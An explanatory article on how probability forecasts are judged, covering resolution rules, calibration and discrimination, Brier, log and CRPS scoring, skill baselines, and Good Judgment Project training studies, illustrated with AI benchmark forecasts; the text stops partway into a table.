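# Forecasting as a measurable skill, and the record of AI forecasts from 2023 to 2025

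## What makes a probability forecast good?

A probability forecast states the chance, from 0 to 100%, that a precisely defined event will happen, or spreads chances over the possible values of a quantity or date. Weather services issue them every day, and the Bank of England publishes its inflation forecasts as a spread of possible outcomes. Researchers, hobbyists and traders now also make them about artificial intelligence, such as how high the best system will score on a certain test by the end of the year, or whether an AI will win a certain competition. The format is useful because anyone can later compare the numbers with what happened. Given enough forecasts from the same person or group, this comparison measures skill.

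Whether an event happens does not make a 70% forecast of it right or wrong.

### Questions that someone can settle

Nobody can score the forecast "AI will improve quickly", because it leaves open which abilities will improve, by how much and by when, so almost any future fits it. To score a forecast such as "There is a 30% chance that a model passes score X on test Y by date Z", someone looks up the best score on test Y when date Z arrives and records a yes or a no next to the forecaster's 30%. Forecasters call this step the question's resolution, and they write the rules for it in advance.

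Good rules are hard to write. One common check is the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future would be able to say for certain whether the event had happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails because even a clairvoyant would need to know what counts as such a goal. "Will the US decline as a world power?" also fails. The usual remedy is to break the vague question into several narrow ones, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050. The drawback is that each narrow question captures only part of what people wanted to know.

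METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, turned the idea that AI progress might become three times faster into a forecasting question. It measured progress by "effective compute", which counts both the extra computing power behind a new model and the computing power that better algorithms save. It asked participants for the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration. Even so, the written explanations suggested that some participants had understood the terms differently.

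Loosely worded questions cause disputes when money is at stake. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, collects cases from Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest exchanges for bets on future events. Polymarket's traders staked over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, then argued over whether a jacket he wore was a suit; the final ruling was no. After US forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Polymarket ruled that no "invasion" had taken place, since its rules required an attempt to take control of territory. At Kalshi, a staff member settles disputes, while Polymarket relies on a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency, who lose money if they vote with the minority. The exchanges sometimes rule differently on the same event. Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions*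 (2026) notes that Polymarket counted the rapper Cardi B's dancing at the Super Bowl as a "performance", while Kalshi in effect gave refunds.

A forecaster who correctly predicted how AI would do at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad could still have lost money on Polymarket by not reading the market's rules. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the contest's six problems, just enough for a gold medal, as Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports. Polymarket had been running a market on whether an AI would win gold by the end of the year. According to Struct, a site that records trades there, the rules named two outside bodies, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Math Olympiad prize, as the source for the answer. The Grand Challenge required an AI whose code was public before the contest began, and the two companies' models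 were private. The last trades on record priced "No" at 99.9 cents on the dollar. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* instead left the decision to two AI researchers who had publicly disagreed about the question, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.

### Calibration, sharpness and discrimination

Instructors at the International Verification Methods Workshop (2007), a course for weather forecasters, asked their class whether a 10% chance of rain was a good forecast if it then rained. The question has no answer, because a single outcome cannot prove a forecast right or wrong unless the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%. The only way to judge other forecasts is to look at many of them together.

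Suppose that it rains on 30 days out of 100. Two forecasters give a chance of rain each morning, and their records come out like this:

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Number of days | Rainy days among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| B | 90% | 20 | 18 |
| B | 15% | 80 | 12 |

Both forecasters are calibrated. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines calibration to mean that events a forecaster gives probability p should happen with frequency p. A said 30%, and it rained on 30% of those days. B said 90% on 20 days, and it rained on 18 of them, or 90%. It also rained on 15% of the days when B said 15%.

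Yet only B is any use to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A's forecast is the same every morning, and anyone with an almanac could have made it. B's forecasts are sharper, meaning that they lie closer to 0 or 100%. They also discriminate, meaning that B gives higher chances to the days when rain comes than to the days when it doesn't. Averaged over the 30 rainy days, B's stated chance was 60%; over the 70 dry days it was about 17%. For A both averages are 30%. (Much of the technical literature has a closely related property that it calls "resolution", which has nothing to do with the settling of a question.)

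Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so any forecaster can achieve it by announcing extreme probabilities. A forecaster C could sort the days into the same two groups as B but announce a 100% chance of rain for the first group and 0% for the second. C's forecasts would be as sharp as possible and would separate the two groups just as B's do. But it stayed dry on two of the days when C was certain of rain, and it rained on 12 of the days when C ruled rain out. C is therefore poorly calibrated, because calibration also depends on the outcomes.

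This reasoning underlies the principle proposed in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) that a forecast should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Statisticians often judged forecasts by calibration checks alone, and the paper used a simulation to show how little such a check can reveal. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number at random from a bell curve around zero, then drew the outcome from a second bell curve centred on that number. An "ideal" forecaster knew the first number and stated the second curve exactly. A "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run record and stated the same wide curve every time, much as A does with rain. The standard check records the percentile of the stated curve at which each outcome landed; for a calibrated forecaster, the outcomes should spread evenly over the percentiles.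 Both forecasters passed, as did two others whose individual forecasts had built-in errors that cancelled out over the run. The width of their ranges distinguished the ideal forecaster from the climatological one. A range with a 90% chance of holding the outcome was about 3.3 units wide for the ideal forecaster and 4.7 for the climatological one.

In 2007 the principle was partly a conjecture. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) later proved it for forecasts that are calibrated in the sense of the rain example, where the outcomes match the stated chances within each group of identical forecasts. Among those, the sharpest forecasts have the best expected accuracy. If it rains on 90% of B's 90% days and 15% of B's 15% days, the difference between B's forecasts reflects a real difference in the chance of rain, so for a calibrated forecaster sharpness and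 discrimination rise together. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) notes that not everyone accepts sharpness as a separate test.

Pairs like A and B occur in practice. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) compares two American sources of inflation forecasts, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the University of Michigan's survey of households. The two looked about equally well calibrated, but the professionals were significantly better at discrimination. The test could not rule out that the households' forecasts had no discrimination at all.

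Measuring all of this takes many questions. If 20 events each have a true chance of 70%, the number that happen will fall between 12 and 16 about three times in four, and 12 is the number a forecaster who said 60% would expect. Sets of AI questions are often not much larger than 20. Their outcomes also tend to be correlated, since one unexpectedly strong model can settle several questions at once, so 20 AI questions may hold less information than 20 unrelated ones.

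### Forecasters, crowds and prices

Forecaster A's 30% is a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. A base rate is a sensible starting point, but people often neglect it when they have a vivid story to go on. It can be hard to decide which cases are comparable. For a new AI test, one forecaster may look at how fast scores rose on earlier tests, while another looks at how long hard problems in the field have usually taken to solve, so their starting estimates may be far apart.

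Superforecasters, who appear often in studies of AI forecasts, are people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The name comes from a contest that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues took the top 2% of the first year's participants and put them in teams together (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so a superforecaster's record usually covers political questions over a few months, and whether the skill carries over to forecasting AI needs to be tested.

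Domain experts are people chosen for their knowledge of the subject, regardless of their forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the XPT, a 2022 contest in which 169 people from the two groups forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The line between the groups is not always clear. For its survey on faster AI progress, METR counted people as experts if they had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI, and it had only eight experts.

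Studies usually report a group's median, which is the middle forecast when all the forecasts are ranked from lowest to highest. Combining many people's judgments generally gives a more accurate forecast than relying on one person, as Mellers and colleagues note from earlier research, because individual errors partly cancel. A few extreme forecasts also barely change the median. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse a survey of forecasts for 2025. The median forecast for the best score on a hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. However, a median doesn't show how much people disagreed, and it will be wrong if everyone has misjudged something in the same direction.

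Prediction markets combine opinions through trading. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At one point, a "Yes" contract in Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* cost 30 cents. A trader who thought the chance was 50% would expect to get back 50 cents for every 30 spent, and so had a reason to buy, pushing the price up. A trader who thought the chance was 10% had a reason to sell, pushing it down. The price where buying and selling balance is a rough estimate of the probability, here 30%. It is rough because trading costs money and ties it up until the question resolves, which may take years, and because few people in a small market bother to correct a mistaken price.

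A market price is also only a probability, so candidates priced at 95% should lose one race in 20. If they never lost, the prices would be too low, which is also miscalibration. In August 2026 both big exchanges gave Francesca Hong overwhelming odds of winning a Democratic primary in Wisconsin, and Hong lost. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*, treats this as a blow to platforms with a near-infallible reputation, but one such loss is consistent with good calibration.

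### The tests that AI forecasts refer to

Most AI forecasts that people have been able to score are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for AI systems. The table also includes a contest for humans and a measure that METR calculates from many tasks of different lengths.

| Yardstick | What it measures |
|---|---|
| MATH | A model answers problems from high-school mathematics competitions. |
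| MMLU | A model answers multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. |
| QuALITY | A model answers multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long, which skimming is often not enough to get right. |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | The best high-school students in the world try to prove six difficult results over two days each year, and AI developers now test their systems on the same problems. |
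| FrontierMath | A model attempts extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | A model writes programs to solve problems from elite programming contests. |
| SWE-bench Verified | A model fixes 500 real faults and gaps in Python software, which human reviewers have screened for errors. |
| METR's time horizon | This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. |

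By December 2026 the strongest AI models can often do software work that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and many of the tests that looked hard in 2025 are now fairly easy for them. AI systems have also helped settle long-standing open problems in mathematics, including a conjecture about distances between points in a plane that Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

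## How does a scoring rule measure forecasting skill?

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, and a forecaster's score is the average of that number over many questions. The most popular rule comes from meteorology, where forecasters had argued for half a century about how to grade forecasts. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would earn a good grade than to predict the weather, and this tempted them to forecast something they did not expect. Brier intended his score to give them no reason to do so.

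### The Brier score

For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

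Brier's version added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", which doubles every score, so his scale ran from 0 to 2. In his example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. The forecaster scored 0.19, while someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. On the modern scale, those scores are 0.095 and 0.21. Some forecasting tournaments still use the older scale, so readers need to know which scale a published score uses. On the modern scale, a score of 0.3 is worse than saying 50% every time would earn, but it is fairly good on the older one.

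The formula has hardly changed since. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses it to measure how well AI models forecast real events.

### Why honesty gets the best score

Suppose that a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q. With probability p the event happens and the forecaster scores (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

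p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first part, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on the report. The second part is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p, so any report other than the honest one makes the expected score worse. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.21 if they report 70%, 0.25 if they report 90% and 0.30 if they report 100%.

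A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs, and strictly proper if misreporting always worsens it. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the term to a 1968 paper and the idea to 1952 or earlier.

It may seem simpler to skip the squaring and average the plain distance between forecast and outcome, known as the absolute error. The expected score then becomes

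p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p).

This is a straight line in q. If p is above 50%, the line slopes down, so the best report is 100%; if p is below 50%, the best report is 0%. Our forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. When p is 50%, every report has the same expected score, as Hoessly (2025) notes in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. Under this rule, a sensible forecaster would round every probability to 0 or 100% and throw away most of what they know. The "linear score", the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, is one minus this score. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, describes it as improper but still in common use.

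The proof assumes that forecasters want the best expected score. In a contest that pays only the winner, they want to come first instead, and a forecaster in the middle of the rankings may have a better chance of doing so by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe.

### Splitting the score into calibration and discrimination

A single average doesn't reveal why one forecaster beat another. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

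Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome variance.

Calculating calibration error and discrimination starts with sorting the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. Discrimination is the squared gap between that share and the base rate for all the questions, averaged in the same way. Outcome variance is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them.

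For the 100 days of rain forecasts in the previous section, the base rate was 30%, so the outcome variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A said 30% every day, B said 90% on 20 days and 15% on the other 80, and C rounded B's forecasts to 100% and 0%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
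| C | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

B's discrimination is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.3)² = 0.072 + 0.018 = 0.09. This is the whole difference between A's and B's scores, because both are perfectly calibrated. C's false certainty worsens its score by only 0.02, so C still scores much better than A.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains the two parts by replacing each probability in a forecaster's record with how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that probability. The resulting improvement in the Brier score is the calibration error. For C, each 100% becomes 90% and each 0% becomes 15%, which turns C into B and improves the score from 0.14 to 0.12. Discrimination is the difference between the corrected forecasts' score and the score from always forecasting the base rate. A always forecasts the base rate, so C's discrimination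 is 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09.

Anyone who has seen enough of C's forecasts can make this correction, as long as C's habits don't change. No such correction could turn A into B, because A's forecasts contain no information about which days will be wet. In teaching material on weather forecasts, Zhu and Ebert make the general point that statistical adjustment can repair calibration afterwards but cannot add discrimination. Discrimination is therefore harder to obtain than calibration for a user with a long record to work from.

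Merkle and Hartman (2018) explain in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the method works better for rain forecasts than for tournaments with questions on many subjects. Analysts usually have to round the forecasts to make the groups large enough. In small groups the frequencies also vary by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will appear to have some calibration error.

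The base rate is a more awkward problem, because on a mixed set of questions it depends on how the questions happen to be worded. Suppose that half of the rain questions had asked "Will it stay dry?" and that 15 of the 30 wet days fell in that half. A would say 30% to one half and 70% to the other, and the base rate of "yes" would be 50%. A's Brier score would still be 0.21, but it would now consist of an outcome variance of 0.25 minus a discrimination of 0.04. A would seem to have gained some discrimination without knowing any more about the weather. Merkle and Hartman deal with this by averaging the results over many possible ways of labelling the answers.

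### The log score, and the argument over which to use

The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It dates back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good and is also strictly proper. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so many people drop the minus sign and read the score as a penalty, as in this table, which uses natural logarithms.

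| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, but the second forecaster's log penalty is 2.3 higher. The difference between the penalties for 10% and 1% is also 2.3, because the probability is ten times smaller in both cases. The log penalty for giving 0% to an event that happens is infinite, so later forecasts can't bring the forecaster's average back down.

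The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. C beats A on the Brier score but comes last on the log score. Averaged over the 100 days, A's log penalty is 0.61, B's is 0.40, and C's is infinite, because it rained on 12 days when C had ruled out rain.

If an event has a 10% chance of happening, and one forecaster puts it at 0% and another at 25%, their expected Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.1125. The forecaster who called the event impossible therefore gets the better (lower) score. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson considers that forecast a disaster and the 25% forecast not so bad. Jewson thinks the log score gets such cases right, and recommends that meteorologists stop using the Brier score altogether.

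Whether Jewson is right depends on what people will use the forecasts for. For example, a town should build flood barriers if the chance of a flood is higher than the barriers' cost divided by the damage they would prevent, so each town has its own threshold. If the true chance is 10% and the forecast is 0%, towns with thresholds below 10% won't build when they should. If the forecast is 25%, towns with thresholds between 10% and 25% will build when they shouldn't. Gneiting and Raftery explain, following earlier work by Mark Schervish, that proper scores for yes-or-no events amount to averages over decisions like these. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, so the 25% forecast scores worse because it leads to wrong decisions over a wider range of thresholds. The log score gives a threshold t a weight proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 25 times as large at 1% as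 at 50%. The log score is therefore the better choice if the important decisions depend on whether a risk is nearer 1% or 0.01%.

The two rules also treat overconfidence differently. Suppose the true chance is 80% and two forecasters say 70% and 90%. On the Brier score, each can expect to lose 0.01 compared with a forecast of 80%. On the log score, the expected loss is 0.026 for the cautious forecaster and 0.044 for the overconfident one. Machete (2011) proved in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that when two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount, the one closer to 50% has the better expected log score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may be suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous.

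The log score also has a direct meaning. If the questions are independent, the sum of a forecaster's log scores is the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the full set of outcomes. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) counts this as an advantage but finds other features of the log score undesirable for training forecasters. Gneiting and colleagues object that the score lacks robustness, meaning that a few extreme results can dominate the average. This matters in practice for questions about AI, where a forecaster can be right about the technology but have a 99% forecast scored as wrong because of a clause in the question's rules.

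Machete found no agreed criterion for choosing one proper rule over another. For questions whose probabilities are mostly between 10% and 90%, the choice seldom matters much. For rare events, the log score is the better choice despite being noisier, because the Brier score hardly separates a good forecaster from a careless one.

### Forecasts of quantities and dates

Many forecasts about AI concern a number, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year, and forecasters state a spread of chances over its possible values. The usual rule for these is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler. It builds on the Brier score. For any threshold, say 35%, the forecast implies a probability that the result will be at or below it, and once the result is known that probability has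 a Brier score. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all possible thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1[y ≥ x])² dy,

where F(y) is the stated probability of a result no higher than y, x is the actual result, and the bracket is 1 for thresholds at or above x and 0 for those below.

The CRPS also equals the average distance between the forecast and the result, minus half the average distance between two values drawn at random from the forecast. Suppose a forecaster spreads the probability evenly between 30% and 50%. If the result is 50%, the average distance to it is 10 points. Two random draws are 6.7 points apart on average, and half of that is 3.3, so the CRPS is 6.7 points. If the result is 40%, the CRPS is only 1.7 points. For someone who names a single number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the result. A person who said "40%" would score 0 if the result was 40% and 10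 points if it was 50%.

The log score also works for quantities, using the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the actual result and ignoring how much probability lay nearby. Gneiting and Raftery report a dispute over whether nearby probability should count. The statistician José Bernardo argued that only the probability a scientist gives to a small interval around the true value should matter, whereas atmospheric scientists have wanted to give credit for near misses, as the CRPS does. Gneiting and Raftery also describe a loophole that came up at a forecasting challenge in Southampton in 2005. When forecasters submit continuous curves for an answer that can take only certain values, such as whole numbers, they can improve their log scores by adding tall, thin spikes at those values.

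Calibration needs a different check for forecasts of a quantity, because hardly any two are the same and so they can't be sorted into groups to compare. The percentile check from the previous section can be used instead. When the results don't spread evenly over the percentiles, the pattern helps to diagnose the fault. Results that pile up at both ends suggest that the forecast ranges are too narrow, while too many in the middle mean that the ranges are too wide. If the results lean towards the high percentiles, the forecasts were too low.

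A rougher check counts how many results fell inside the stated 90% ranges. For a calibrated forecaster, about two results out of 20 should fall outside, and five or more would do so only about 4% of the time if the questions are independent. The same check works for dates. If milestones keep arriving before the 10th percentile of someone's forecasts, that person expects things too late. However, an event that hasn't happened yet has no percentile, and leaving such events out would bias the sample toward early arrivals.

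The CRPS can show differences in skill that this check misses. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal and climatological forecasters both passed the check, but the CRPS averaged 0.56 for the first and 0.78 for the second.

### Skill compared with a simple baseline

A score means little without a baseline, the score someone could get with no effort. A skill score measures how much of the possible improvement over that baseline a forecaster achieved. For the Brier score, it is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. With A's constant 30% forecast as the baseline, B's skill score is 1 − 0.12/0.21, or 43%, and C's is 33%. A forecaster who does worse than the baseline has a negative skill score.

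A skill score depends heavily on the baseline. The base rate is the usual choice, but Siegert says it is often a poor one, because many things persist from one period to the next or follow a trend. Siegert's example is a set of forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, made one to three months ahead by an American climate model. Their average CRPS was 0.138 degrees. The long-run record of all summers scored 0.22, and a simple rule based on the previous summer's temperature scored 0.18. The model's skill was 37% against the first baseline but 23% against the second, because Europe was warming and the previous summer was a better guide than the average.

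A forecast of no change can be hard to beat. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the north-western United States, across 5,136 forecasts. The simplest method used the latest measurement as its central forecast and based the range around it on the errors of its 19 most recent forecasts. Its 90% ranges contained the actual wind speed 89.2% of the time, about as good as the two sophisticated methods' 90.4% and 88.4%.

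AI benchmark scores have been rising quickly, so "no change" is an easy baseline to beat and "the trend continues" is a harder one. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 5% to 20% last year, a forecaster predicts 30% for the end of this year, and the actual figure is 45%. The forecaster is off by 15 points. "No change" (20%) would have been off by 25 points and "the trend continues" (35%) by 10, so the forecaster beat the first baseline but not the second.

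Skill scores are useful for describing results but risky as a basis for prizes, because they are generally improper. Suppose organisers calculate skill on a single question, with 30% as the baseline. The baseline's Brier score will be 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Because the forecaster's Brier score is divided by the baseline's, errors count for much more if the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes the probability is 50% would therefore get the best expected skill score by reporting about 16%. Gneiting and Raftery note that the benefit of such hedging becomes negligible when the skill score is based on averages over many independent forecasts.

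### Why scores on different questions are not comparable

Even someone who knew the true probability p of every event would have an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) on each question, which is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.09 for one with a 10% chance. Hoessly points out that such differences between events are large compared with the effect of forecasting errors. Missing the true probability by 10 points adds only 0.01 to the expected score, while moving from events with a 10% chance to events with a 20% chance adds 0.07, even if every forecast matches the true probability.

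In Hoessly's simulations, which used medical data, a model that knew each person's exact risk of being a smoker had a typical Brier score of 0.168. A model that overstated everyone's risk of osteoporosis by 10 points scored better, at 0.064, because osteoporosis is much rarer. Worse forecasts can also score better when the base rates match. In two other simulations, about half of the events happened. Perfect forecasts scored 0.200 where the true probabilities were bunched towards 50%, while forecasts with random errors of up to 20 points scored 0.179 where the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

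A forecasting site with a Brier score of 0.10 on elections and 0.20 on AI may be equally skilled at both, because the AI questions may have been harder. Nor can we fairly compare two people who chose which questions to answer, since one may have picked the easy ones. A forecast made a week before the deadline is also usually easier than one made a year before, so a fair comparison needs forecasts made on the same questions at the same time. In the US intelligence agency's tournament that produced the superforecasters, competitors had to update their forecasts daily. Merkle and Hartman describe how the organisers averaged the daily scores within each question before averaging across questions, so that a question open for months counted no more than one that closed within a week.

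### How many questions it takes

Luck affects scores even when the forecasts are perfect. In one of Hoessly's simulations, a forecaster who knew every true probability answered 300 questions. The typical score was 0.167, but in 95% of the runs the score fell between 0.144 and 0.190. With 1,000 questions, the range was still 0.154 to 0.179.

Comparing two people on the same questions removes some of this luck, because a surprising outcome often hurts both. To see how much remains, subtract one forecaster's Brier score from the other's on each question. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is typical of two people who are 20 points apart on questions near 50%, then the average difference over n independent questions has a standard error of 0.2/√n. Researchers usually want a gap of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously. For a gap of 0.02 this requires

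2 × 0.2/√n = 0.02, so √n = 20 and n = 400.

A gap of 0.02 is meaningful, because a forecaster would lose that much by missing the true probability by 14 points on every question. With 100 questions, however, it is only one standard error, and chance often produces a gap that large. With 400 questions, a true gap of 0.02 would still show up as less than two standard errors about half the time, so 400 is a bare minimum. An 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about 800 questions.

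Differences are easier to detect between forecasters who mostly agree. The standard deviation of the difference between B's and C's scores is about 0.1, so 100 days of rain forecasts are just enough to put their gap of 0.02 at two standard errors. Few sets of AI questions are close to that large. With 20 questions and a standard deviation of 0.2, the gap would have to be about 0.09 to reach two standard errors, which is as large as the gap between B and a forecaster who knows only the base rate. If the outcomes tend to move together, it would have to be even larger.

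## Can forecasting skill be trained?

Forecasters who see their scores can try to improve them, and weather forecasters get the chance almost every day. Someone who keeps saying 30% and then sees rain on half of those days has good reason to start saying 50%. In 1984 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported that meteorologists were very well calibrated when they forecast rain. Mellers and colleagues mention similar results for expert bridge players estimating their chances of making a contract and for people betting on horse races. All of these people made the same kind of forecast repeatedly and soon learned clearly whether they had been right.

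### Forecasting with and without feedback

Feedback may not be the only reason meteorologists and bridge players are well calibrated. Meteorologists also have computer models, and people with poor judgment may give up bridge. Laboratory experiments can test feedback more directly. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published one on calibration training in 1980, and several such experiments have found that feedback improves probability judgments, sometimes after only a small amount. Simply telling people about a bias such as overconfidence is easier but much less effective.

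Many laboratory studies are limited by their participants, who were students with little reason to care about the task. The training was also often a single session of 10 or 15 minutes, so the results don't show whether people would still forecast better months later, on real events. Some organisations have adopted the method anyway. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a calibration game that the grant-making foundation commissioned for its staff and later released to the public.

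Political experts get much less feedback than meteorologists because it may take years to find out whether a forecast about the next election was right. For this reason, the project that the psychologist Philip Tetlock described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) took almost 20 years. Experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping its position or strengthening it. According to the publisher's summary of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing.

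Lack of feedback could explain this result. Another possible explanation is that politics is mostly unpredictable more than a few months ahead, in which case no amount of training would help much. To find out, someone had to train some political forecasters and not others, then compare their scores.

### The Good Judgment Project's experiments

Mellers, Tetlock and others did this in the Good Judgment Project, one of five university-based groups that competed in the US intelligence research agency's tournament from 2011 to 2015. The project's volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree, almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, and they had to complete about two hours of tests before starting, so they were not typical of the public. In the first year, 1,593 of them gave probabilities and another 653 traded in prediction markets.

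The project randomly assigned forecasters to probability training, scenario training or no training. Probability training taught people to look for comparable past cases, average the estimates of polls, models and experts, and watch for overconfidence. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, and to avoid predicting too much change or giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Each course took about 45 minutes at the start of the year. All forecasters, trained or not, could see their own Brier scores, so the experiment measured what training added beyond feedback.

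Both courses improved accuracy in the first year. After that, the project dropped scenario training as a separate course but tested probability training for three more years with new questions. The table shows how much better trained forecasters' average Brier score was, among people who answered more than 30 questions.

| Tournament year | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score |
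|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

The 10% improvement was small in absolute terms. The tournament used Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, on which people working alone typically scored about 0.4 in the middle weeks of a question. The gain was therefore about 0.04, or 0.02 on the modern scale. Two people who differed by that much would need to answer at least 400 questions to be fairly sure the difference was real. The project could detect the gain because it compared hundreds of people, and luck is an unlikely explanation because the gain recurred on four sets of questions.

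Excluding people who answered few questions could have biased the comparison between trained and untrained forecasters if training affected who kept answering. Trained forecasters did answer fewer questions in the first year. But Mellers and colleagues also found a clear benefit from training when they included nearly everyone from the first two years.

Training improved both calibration and discrimination. Forecasters in every group were overconfident, but those without training were more so. The worst errors came from forecasts of 100%, which were right only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth.

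The evidence is less clear on which parts of the training helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which of ten principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparable past cases had better scores, but those that used principles about politics, such as considering the influence of international institutions, did not. Forecasts that mentioned a post-mortem had worse scores, probably because people hold post-mortems after they have been wrong. These correlations therefore may not reflect the effects of the principles themselves.

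Good forecasting methods can still produce a bad score on a single question. In 2011, forecasters estimated the chance that government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as time passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

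### Teams and superforecasters

The project also randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams. Teams did better than people working alone, including those who could see the range of other people's forecasts, although critics of teamwork had expected members to copy each other's mistakes or leave the work to others. Members who commented more also tended to be more accurate. Teams received extra training in how to criticise forecasts constructively, so the benefit may not come from discussion alone.

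After the first year, the project put the 60 best forecasters, five from each experimental group, into five elite teams of 12. These were the first superforecasters. The table gives the second year's average Brier scores, on the original scale, for questions open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
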